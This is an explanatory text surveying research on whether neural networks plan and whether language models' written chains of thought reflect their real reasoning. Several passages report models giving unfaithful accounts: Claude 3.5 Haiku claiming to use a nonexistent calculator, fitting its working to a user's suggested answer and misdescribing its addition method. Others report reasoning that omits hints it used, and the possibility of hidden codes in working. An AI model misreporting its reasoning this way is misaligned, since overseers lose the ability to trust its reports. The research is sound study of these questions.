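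Search is hard to distinguish from an absorbed policy by watching what a system does. If roadworks lengthen the drive from the market to the station to 8 minutes, the route through the market takes 11 minutes, and a driver who still compares routes will switch to the bridge, while a driver acting out of habit won't. But a network trained on millions of different maps might switch too, because it has learned how the best choice depends on the travel times. Almost every chess game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data, and the network of Ruoss and colleagues still plays well. Good performance on new problems can therefore rule out a stored list of answers, but not an absorbed policy. The theorem that competent agents encode a world model doesn't rule out an absorbed policy either, since it covers policies of both kinds.

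A better clue is whether the system benefits from extra time, because a search can use it to examine more possibilities. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the policy network of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 when it guided a search program. By the usual rating formula, the version with search would score about 96% of the points against the version without it. But this search runs outside the network, where anyone can observe it. A network might also search within its own layers, and checking for that requires examining its activations.

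### Looking ahead in chess

Leela's network is a useful test case because it is an absorbed policy by design. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that its developers train it to predict how often a search program visits each possible move. The search program visits promising moves more often, so the network learns to favour them without running a search.

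*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies this network without the search program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and picks a move in one forward pass. The paper selects about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations should represent the rook move before it plays the knight move.

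The researchers slightly changed each position, for example by removing a piece, so that the network's preferred move changed but the weaker version's output hardly did. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Copying those for the third move's destination square, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, copying activations for the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would turn 50% into 37%.

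Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Deleting that connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to less than 18%. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. But the results concern a single line of play, and the researchers note that they didn't test whether the network compares different lines.

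Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for a comparison between alternative moves in 609 puzzles where the network gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves. Disrupting the activations for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The later moves of both lines therefore affect the choice, as they would in a search. Cruz also found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, but concedes that sophisticated pattern matching might explain the results. For example, the network might have one detector for each type of attack, and disrupting either would favour the other because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 100%.

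The network can also find the right move and then not play it. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would have chosen had it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the winning move, but the final output was a different move. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. Its activations still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found.

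The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network played. A search that compared just those two positions would have corrected the mistake. The researchers steered the activations in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A general preference for safe moves seems to have outweighed the result of looking ahead. In these puzzles the network meets the first part of the definition better than the last, since it predicts a good result but doesn't choose the move that leads to it.

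### Forming and revising plans in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a definition of planning close to the four steps. A planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries its activations over from one round of computation to the next, and it runs three rounds before each move. It learned by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search program or model of the game.

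The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Other probes predicted how the agent itself would move.

To test whether the agent was using these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then changed its activations to encode "never" along the short route and to encode the first step of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases for walking and 56% to 81% for boxes. Similar changes in random directions succeeded in at most 34% of cases for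 walking and 32% for boxes, so the encoded plans guide the agent's actions.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. It comes mainly from examples, such as one in which the agent seems to plan a direct route for a box and then replaces it with a longer route that works. The agent also solved more levels when the researchers made it stand still for five turns before starting, and this benefit emerged during training along with the encoded plans. This is what we would expect if the agent were using the extra time to improve its plans. The probes also became better at predicting what the agent would later do, but that could just mean that it was settling on a plan, good or bad.

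None of these systems is a general language model. The chess networks score moves or positions, and the Sokoban agent can only move around a grid. Their training also rewards good long-term choices much more directly than predicting ordinary text does. The systems show that a network can learn to look ahead and revise plans without a programmer building in the procedure, but language models have to be tested separately.

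### Why training can teach a model to skip planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a simple test of lookahead, the path-star task. Several separate paths lead away from a starting point, and the model has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 88, and the correct path is 7, 12, 40, 3, 88. Four other paths begin at 7. The prompt lists all the connections, such as "40 to 3" and "7 to 12", in random order, followed by the start and the goal. The numbers change from one problem to the next, so the model can't memorise the paths.

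The only difficult choice is the first step. Five connections lead away from 7, and the model has to work out that only the one to 12 leads to 88. It could follow all five paths to their ends, or trace the single path back from 88 through 3 and 40 to 12.

During training, the network always receives the true preceding text. To predict 40, it receives "7, 12" and only has to find the connection that starts with 12. To predict 3, it receives "7, 12, 40" and only has to find the connection that starts with 40. This shortcut gives the right answer at every step but the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat" because it relies on hints from the training text.

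Once the network has learned the shortcut, it can learn to look ahead only from its mistakes on 12. To get 12 right, it has to find the point before 88, then the point before that, and so on. One wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so training doesn't reward the network for learning part of the method. With ten possible operations at each step, there are 1,000 combinations for three steps and ten billion for ten, and only one is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from these mistakes alone takes exponentially longer as the number of steps increases.

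When the trained network writes the path without help, it picks a branch at random and follows it to the end, so with d branches it is right 1/d of the time (50% for two branches, 20% for five). Bachmann and Nagarajan found this in transformers and in Mamba, a different kind of network, even though all of them fit 200,000 training examples perfectly. The researchers confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcut by supplying a randomly chosen first step, after which the networks almost always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

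The networks did much better when trained to write the path backwards from the goal. Each step then requires only a lookup, because only one connection leads into each point. These networks still learned by next-token prediction and wrote one token at a time, so the earlier failure came from training on answers in an order that hid the need to look ahead, not from a limit on what systems that write this way can do. The failure also differs from the accumulation of errors that LeCun describes, because the network goes wrong at the first step and then follows that path without further error.

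Another remedy was to hide the correct earlier steps during training and have the network predict the whole path from the prompt. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the network couldn't even fit the training examples. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes the method as inconsistent, but treats the successes as further evidence that showing the correct earlier steps causes the failure.

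Success on this task wouldn't show that a model compares alternatives, because the model, unlike the driver, has only one path to trace back from the goal.

### How many steps models plan without writing them down

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a version of the path-star task in which the model names only the first step. This removes the later steps, which a model could learn by a shortcut, but it also removes partial credit. They trained each model on paths of a single length, so it couldn't learn short paths first and build up to longer ones. Training on a mixture of lengths makes the task much easier. They cite work by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on such a mixture learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

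To compare problems with different numbers of branches, Xu and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of branches. A model that is right 60% of the time with five branches has a skill of (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives the longest path on which each model did detectably better than guessing for at least one value of k.

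| Model | How it learned the task | Longest path, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's success at three steps shows that the failure Bachmann and Nagarajan found isn't universal. But the limit rises slowly with size, and giving the small transformer 32 layers instead of 8 didn't raise it. Larger models mainly got better at handling more branches. The figures for the two OpenAI models are less certain because the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples per setting and couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4.

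A model can also do better than guessing and still be wrong most of the time. On six-step paths with ten branches, GPT-5.4 had a skill of 0.36, which means it was right about 42% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The limit seems to come more from discovering the method than from carrying it out. Qwen3-32B learned nothing useful from training on six-step problems, but after training on five-step problems, it did better than chance on paths of up to eight steps.

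When the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the correct path, in order from the goal back towards the start, so it was probably tracing that path backwards rather than comparing branches. The fine-tuned models' mistakes on longer paths fit the same explanation. In 95% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B named a point further along the correct branch instead of the first step. A model that traced the path back from the goal but stopped too soon would make this mistake, whereas one that misjudged which branch was best would name the first step of a wrong branch. The depth ceiling is therefore mainly a limit on how far a model can look ahead without writing out the steps, and is little evidence of how many alternatives it can compare.

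*Internal Planning in Language Models* looked more directly for alternatives. The researchers trained small models to find paths in graphs with two correct paths and one decoy, which shared no points except their endpoints. For problems that a model solved, they compared how much its activations before the answer revealed about the correct path it didn't write and about the decoy. To measure this, they compressed the activations into a small set of codes and calculated mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

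On four-point paths, the activations of models with ordinary next-token training carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On six-point paths, the ratio was only 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. Models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 and 1.8. The models evidently retained some information about a correct answer they didn't give, at least on the shorter paths.

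The researchers also measured how quickly information about later tokens fades. In an artificial language with mostly local rules, the activations carried only about a fifth as much information about the model's state ten tokens later as about its state for the next token. On the short paths, the activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which is consistent with the model working backwards from the goal.

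A model can retain information about two paths without comparing them. For example, a model that traces connections back from the goal would come across both correct paths even if it never evaluated either. Mutual information, like a probe, also can't show whether the model uses what its activations encode. Cruz's experiment on the chess network comes closer to testing for comparison, since it disrupted one alternative and measured the effect on the choice of the other.

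### Search written out in words

A language model can also compare alternatives in its chain of thought. For the driving problem, it might write that the bridge takes 9 minutes and the market 7, that the quarry is a dead end, and that it will therefore go to the market. If it chooses the market because of what it wrote, it has met all four parts of the definition, even though it made the comparison in written text.

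Sometimes a separate program organises the search. Bachmann and Nagarajan mention methods such as tree-of-thought, in which a model explores several partial solutions and can return to an earlier one if the current one fails. If the program decides which options to keep and when to go back, the program and the model carry out the search together. A reasoning model that writes "that doesn't work, so try the market" makes those decisions itself.

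This kind of backtracking means giving up an option and returning to an earlier choice. Xu and colleagues use the word for tracing a path back from its goal. When they trained models to write out that procedure, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. None of their models came close to that without writing, so the written steps almost certainly helped. But a model following this procedure never proposes or rejects a wrong branch, so its success isn't evidence that it searches in writing.

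Phrases such as "wait" and "let me try another way" do not by themselves show that a model is comparing alternatives, because it could pick them up from its training text without evaluating anything. The reward that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero did not depend on the content of the written reasoning, so it did not directly require rejected options to be bad ones. Bush and colleagues compare the self-corrections in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning to the plan revisions they saw in an agent playing Sokoban. The comparison is reasonable, but they tested the Sokoban agent by changing its encoded plans and watching it follow the new ones, and they report no such test of the written corrections.

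A researcher could begin by checking whether a model rejects bad options more often than good ones. Suppose each problem has two options, the model's first proposal is right half the time, and it switches to the other option whenever it rejects one. If it rejects 90% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones, its final answer will be right 90% of the time. If it rejects half of each, its final answer will be right 50% of the time, the same as if it never reconsidered. The model's written reasoning might look equally thoughtful in both cases.

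A model could also work out the answer in its activations and then correctly reject the other options for show. This is less likely on problems that the model can't solve without writing out steps. The problems should also have several routes of different lengths to the goal, so that the model can't find the answer by tracing one path back. The researcher could then change a predicted result in the working, such as by making the route through the market take 17 minutes instead of 7, and let the model continue. If the comparison determines its choice, the model should now choose the route over the bridge, unless it corrects the change. This is a special case of testing whether an answer depends on the written steps, but it also checks whether the model uses the predicted results to choose between the options.

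Training may also remove search from a model's written reasoning. Sandmann and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers trains the model on its own successful chains of thought, much as Leela's network learns from the results of its search program. A model that used to try three routes before finding the right one may learn to propose it immediately. If its working then contains fewer rejected options, it may have become better at the task while searching less.

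## Drawing the conclusion from the stated reasons

A model can write down several options, reject all but one, and still have picked its answer for some other reason. People do this too. Suppose a manager decides not to hire a job applicant because he dislikes her, and only then notices that she lacks a required licence. He now has a good argument for his decision, but he didn't infer the decision from it. Inferring a conclusion means basing it on premises, and someone can believe the premises and the conclusion without having based one on the other.

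### What basing involves

On Boghossian's account of basing, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think* that this doesn't require thoughts about one's own thoughts. It does have to be something the thinker does, which is why we can blame people for reasoning badly. A gambler who takes a losing streak to show that a win is due has made an inference, though a bad one.

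The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require less of an inference. Their "bare inferential transitions" can be fast and unconscious. A step from one thought to another qualifies if both thoughts have a sentence-like structure, a rule built into the mind applies to that structure, and nothing else intervenes. One such rule goes from "X is F" and "if X is F, then X is G" to "X is G", whatever F and G stand for. A mind can have this rule even if it often breaks it, as long as its steps would fit the rule if it made no errors.

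Cameron Buckner sets a still lower bar and treats inference as a refined kind of association. Some lions have learned that a giraffe, normally dangerous to attack, is safe prey when stuck in a sandy riverbed. Buckner counts a lioness as making an inference when she recognises such a situation and attacks.

Language models could easily meet Buckner's standard. To apply Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, researchers would have to find structured representations in the network and a rule that operates on them. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers lack some of this structure. Boghossian's standard is the hardest to apply because, like Valaris's view, it depends on what counts as a network's own take on the evidence.

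Gottlieb and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on choosing between these accounts. An inference should respond to reasons, but reasons don't remove an association. If a fish dish once made you sick, its smell may nauseate you even after you learn that somebody had poisoned that serving. The association fades if you smell the dish many times without getting sick, or if you come to connect the smell with something pleasant.

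Gottlieb and colleagues argue that developers change language models only in the ways that change associations. Further pretraining resembles repeated harmless exposure, and training on human ratings resembles reward and punishment. Telling a chatbot that Baltimore isn't in Texas looks more like giving it a reason, but they locate a model's beliefs in its weights, which stay fixed during a chat. On their view, the model can't come to believe what the user says, so it can't act on it as a reason. They conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate.

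The argument that a model can't form new beliefs because its weights are fixed is doubtful. A person with severe amnesia who is told that the shop shuts at five and that it is now six can conclude that the shop is shut, although she will soon forget the conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, and a network's activations might contain such judgements. They also concede that models can pick up a rule such as y = 2x + 1 from a few examples in a prompt, and that this doesn't look much like association.

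The philosopher Robert Brandom treats giving reasons as a public act in which speakers take on commitments and have to withdraw or repair them if they conflict. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, applied this standard to Claude Sonnet's answer to whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad pressed the model with more moralised language and then with a supposed research finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and talked about revising its position, but didn't clearly take back what it had said. One answer from one model is thin evidence, and many people who can reason are just as evasive. Brandom's standard is also about what speakers do with their reasons after giving them, whereas the manager's problem was that the argument played no part in his decision.

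### Working that matches the computation, and working that doesn't

When a model writes out its working before giving an answer, the working may have produced the answer, or the model may have reached it by different reasoning or by none. Anthropic's researchers found examples of all three cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing its features, as they did for Dallas and Austin.

In a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the features showed the model calculating the root of 64, which matched its written working. It got the same result whatever answer the user suggested. In a problem involving the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator and seems to have guessed. The researchers found no sign of any calculation, though their method could have missed one.

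In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the answer, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model changed its working to fit. Dividing by 5 is a sensible way to find a cosine that gives the user's answer, so the model did reason, but it worked backwards from that answer rather than following the steps it wrote down.

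Haiku's account of how it adds is also wrong. To add 36 and 59, it used one route to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to recall that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating that helix, so the schoolbook account would be wrong for them too.

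Haiku gave this explanation after it had answered, so the explanation can't have produced the answer. The explanation is therefore weaker evidence about chains of thought, which come before the answer. People misreport their reasons too. For example, a shopper may pick a jar because it is at eye level and sincerely say that it was the best brand. A model's false account of its method doesn't show that it used no method, just as the shopper's mistake doesn't show that shoppers can't reason.

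### Editing the working

Tracing features through a long chain of thought is very hard, but anyone with access to the text can edit it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model with 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice tests. In one example, the model's answer depended on its working. The question was about the fictional Huhulians, 30% of whom own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its working and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

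The researchers also cut the working short at various points and asked for an answer. On an algebra test, the full working changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three science tests. The model had little need for the working on the science tests because it could answer between 82% and 96% of the questions correctly without it.

A model can base its answer on its written working even when that working contains bad reasons or doesn't improve accuracy. On logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam, working raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other test except algebra. In a test of completing everyday texts, working lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%.

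Lanham and colleagues checked two other ways the written reasoning might help. Replacing it with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation wasn't enough by itself. Rewording it made little difference, so the model probably wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. Dots might help a newer model more, since Gemini 3 Pro answered more two-step questions correctly when Greenblatt added a list of numbers to the prompt.

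If the answer stays the same after an experimenter inserts a mistake into the model's working, the model may not have used the working, or it may have corrected the mistake. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by reading what the model writes after the edit, or by making changes that can't be detected by checking the working against the question.

### Reasons that the working leaves out

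A researcher can also plant a hint in the question, instead of editing the working, and check whether the working mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method in 2023 and concluded that chains of thought were systematically unfaithful, meaning they misrepresented how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues tried it on reasoning models in 2025. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the models' working mentioned using a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases.

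Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test before criticising it. They recorded a model's normal answer, then added a hint pointing to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and its letter, the letter in the question's metadata, or black squares marking the option. They looked only at cases where the model switched to the suggested option. In three small models, the hint was missing from the working in at least 80% of these cases. But the AI judge that read the working was unreliable. It found only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of those it reported were real.

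Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving something out isn't the same as giving a false account. A short text can't list every influence on an answer. They tested whether the working carried some of the hint's effect by mixing hinted and unhinted versions of the question and the working:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, old working) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old working)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, new working) − P(hinted answer | no hint, old working)

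The "old" working is what the model wrote without the hint, and the "new" working is what it wrote with it. Suppose the model gives the professor's option a probability of 0.10 without the hint. If adding the hint to the question but keeping the old working raises this to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If leaving the hint out but using the new working raises it from 0.10 to 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25.

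The professor's remark had an indirect effect, through the working, that was reliably above zero for all three small models and often about as large as its direct effect. Black squares influenced the answer mainly through the working, while metadata mostly affected it directly. So working that never mentions a hint can still help produce the hinted answer.

But this doesn't make the stated reasons the model's real reasons. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 because the user wanted the answer 4, and then used that number to reach 4. Someone reading the working would see the argument that led to 4, but not why the model wrote it instead of its usual one.

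Zaman and Srivastava also found that sampling more answers sometimes produces one that mentions the hint. When they sampled 16 answers per question from Gemma-3-4b, at least one mentioned the professor for nearly 90% of the questions. Extra samples hardly increased how often the small models mentioned the metadata or black squares. The Gemma result suggests that some omissions are due to chance, but a user who sees only one answer may still get one that omits the hint.

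Faithfulness varies widely among newer models. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 open-weight models with between 7 billion and 685 billion weights. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that their faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. It also reports that reinforcement learning with rewards only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. That is plausible, since such a reward doesn't depend on whether the working is honest.

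### Steps that make little difference

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured how much each step matters. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, asked for an immediate answer, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two movements:

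score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

If the edit lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 with the earlier steps intact, and from 0.30 to 0.10 with them altered, the score is ½ × (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning the edit changed the model's confidence by an average of half a percentage point or less.

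By this standard, about 35% of the steps Kimi-K2.6 wrote on competition mathematics problems were decorative, as were nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. These figures come from 2026 versions of the test on large or recent open models, so the result isn't limited to early chatbots.

The measure probably exaggerates how much of the working is useless, because the model has to answer straight after the step being tested. For example, a model that can't solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one go might write 21, then 42, then 49. Changing 21 to 22 might hardly affect an immediate answer, because the model can't yet do the rest of the calculation. If it continued from 22, though, it would get 51 instead of 49. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some causal routes.

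They also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and found that the models still mostly got the right answer. That test has a similar weakness. Once 49 is written down, you can delete 21 and 42 without losing the answer, but the model may have needed both to get to 49.

Their training experiment avoids this problem. They trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 solutions from which they had removed the low-scoring steps. On new problems from the same collection, its working shrank from an average of 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. About a third of the text it usually wrote was evidently unnecessary for that accuracy, at least once the model had been trained to leave it out.

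Some of the ignored steps were checks. When the researchers altered earlier numbers so that the calculation went wrong, a model sometimes wrote a correct check but still gave the wrong answer. Steering the activations at those steps made the model use the check and recover the right answer in up to about 51% of such cases. Before the steering, the model was much like the manager, with a good argument on the page that didn't affect its conclusion.

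### Working about the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, asked whether a model's working has to be about the problem. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training data included a record of an A* search before each path. A* is a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A checker could replay each record and reject it if any operation was illegal, such as exploring a wall.

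For a second set of networks, the researchers swapped the records between mazes. These networks learned to write a search through an unrelated maze, then the correct path through the one in front of them. The table gives the results before and after reinforcement learning with the same algorithm as DeepSeek-R1. The figure for valid searches is the percentage of correct answers whose search passes the checker.

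| Mazes | Search records in training | Correct paths, before and after (%) | Valid searches, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Right maze | 79.9, 89.6 | 97.1, 98.2 |
| Without loops | Wrong maze | 83.3, 99.5 | 0, 0 |
| With loops | Right maze | 56.2, 89.1 | 81.1, 43.4 |
| With loops | Wrong maze | 89.1, 98.5 | 0, 0 |

A network trained on the loop-free mazes without search records found only 10% of the paths, so irrelevant records helped a great deal. In the mazes with loops, reinforcement learning made the network trained on genuine records much better at finding paths, but its searches got worse.

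The networks trained on swapped records must have found their paths by some computation that the written search doesn't describe. Nobody knows what that computation was, or why the irrelevant text helped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because swapping only some of the records lowered accuracy, while swapping all of them restored it.

The experiment shows that working can help without being meaningful, but not that meaningful working is never used. The researchers compared networks with different training, but they didn't edit a genuine search to see whether the path changed. A network that wrote a valid search in 97% of its correct answers may well have been taking the path from the search. It can't have done so every time, since a similar network found some correct paths after invalid searches on mazes harder than those in its training. On the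 hardest mazes, only about half of that network's correct answers came with a valid search.

Kambhampati, who worked on the maze study, and colleagues argue more broadly in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) against treating the tokens a model produces before its answer as a record of human-like thinking. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares a chain of thought to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words hardly matter if they bring back something useful. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees, saying that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would".

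The maze networks are tiny and never learned ordinary language, so we can't use them to decide which side is right about OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't easily find out, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. When OpenAI's model solved a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026, the company released a rewritten summary of its working, and editing a summary can't show whether the answer depended on the original working.

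### Tokens as the state of a computation

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes how written working can be essential to an answer without explaining it. Imagine you have to solve a problem on a whiteboard, but every ten seconds you lose all memory of what you have done. In each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would do calculations in your head, write down a result, and rely on it after the next reset. You might also use abbreviations or a private code that someone else would misread.

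The model's written tokens play the part of the board. They are the state of the computation, meaning the information that the next step needs in order to continue. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, you multiply the list so far by itself in reverse order and add up the products:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

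A program that writes down one number at a time needs the earlier numbers to calculate 42. But the list doesn't show the multiplications, and other methods could produce the same list, so it isn't a complete account of the computation.

The symbols may also not have their usual meaning. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. It would subtract 10 from every number on the list before each calculation, and at the end it would subtract 10 from 52 to report 42. This program would work just as well, but anyone who read the list literally would misunderstand it.

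In this example, if you change 24 to 25, the program reads it as 15 and reports 44, so the answer depends on what the program wrote. But a reader who took the numbers literally and applied the rule would expect 1,024. An edit shows that the answer was drawn from the written reasons only if the answer changes in the way their ordinary meaning implies. The Huhulian problem comes close to passing this stricter test, because the model changed its answer from 20% to 6%, as anyone reading its working would have done.

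Some evidence suggests that the results in the working matter more than the prose around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the working had little effect on accuracy in tasks such as multiplication. Models trained to store whole numbers in special tokens with no ordinary meaning did even better on five-digit multiplication than models with normal working. The working mattered because it kept values available for later steps, as variables do in a computer program.

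Levy and colleagues go too far when they say without qualification that the written steps are not a faithful explanation, because sometimes the steps are faithful, as in Haiku's square root. They also point out that models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, where "so the total is 42" usually comes before uses of the number 42. This is a reason to expect the words in the steps to keep their ordinary meanings. Experiments on each model would have to test whether reinforcement learning is strong enough to override that pattern and produce a private code.

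In the whiteboard comparison, you would have to redo your unwritten calculations after each reset, but a transformer can reuse unwritten results from earlier tokens, as in pre-caching. Those results depend only on the text so far, so the text still determines everything that happens next. But a token that looks irrelevant may mark a position where the network computed something useful, which might be how searches through the wrong maze helped.

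Passing even the stricter test doesn't show that a system is reasoning. A spreadsheet passes, because changing one price changes the total exactly as it should. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also ask whether the spreadsheet has thoughts, and Boghossian would ask whether it takes the prices to support the total. Failing the test doesn't rule out reasoning either, since a model can reach the answer "Austin" through the intermediate step "Texas" and still write a misleading explanation of its answer.

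## Solving problems unlike those in training

A spreadsheet only does calculations that somebody set up in advance. Many people would be more impressed by a system that solved a problem unlike any it was trained on, and this has become the most popular test of reasoning that doesn't examine mechanism. It meets the independence requirement, and teachers already use it when they put unseen problems in an exam. It also excludes the lookup table, which has no entry for a problem nobody foresaw. But it is hard to say how different a new problem has to be. It is also hard to check how different a problem is, because developers rarely publish their training data.

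### Ways for a problem to be new

Suppose a model's training data includes many problems that ask how far a barge travels in three hours at 6 km/h. A new problem may differ only in its wording, with a cyclist instead of a barge, or only in its numbers. It may also differ in structure, for example by adding a lock that opens once an hour, so the barge has to wait. Or it may need a method that appears nowhere in the training data.

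New numbers are the least demanding change to a problem. A pocket calculator can multiply 8,305,127 by 6,420,913, although probably nobody has ever asked for that product, and few people would say the calculator reasons. The new names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic make memorised answers useless, but they don't require a new method. Nobody can solve a problem that is new in every respect, because they would need some familiar words and ideas even to understand it. Calling a problem new therefore means little without specifying what is new about it.

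Researchers also have to establish that the problem wasn't in the model's training data. Searching that data for exact wording misses translations and paraphrases, and outsiders usually don't have access to it. A sceptic can always suggest that the data included something similar, as Floridi and colleagues did about analogy problems.

Researchers have tried to test models on problems unlike those in training by changing the rules of familiar tasks, training models on data they control, keeping test questions secret, and setting problems that nobody has solved.

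### Arithmetic in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed an assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add in bases other than 10, judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero.

In base 9, you carry when a column reaches nine. To add 27 and 62, you add 7 and 2, write 0 and carry 1, then add 2, 6 and the carried 1, and again write 0 and carry 1, which gives 100. A model that answers 89 has added in base 10, and 89 isn't a valid number in base 9 because base 9 has no digit 9.

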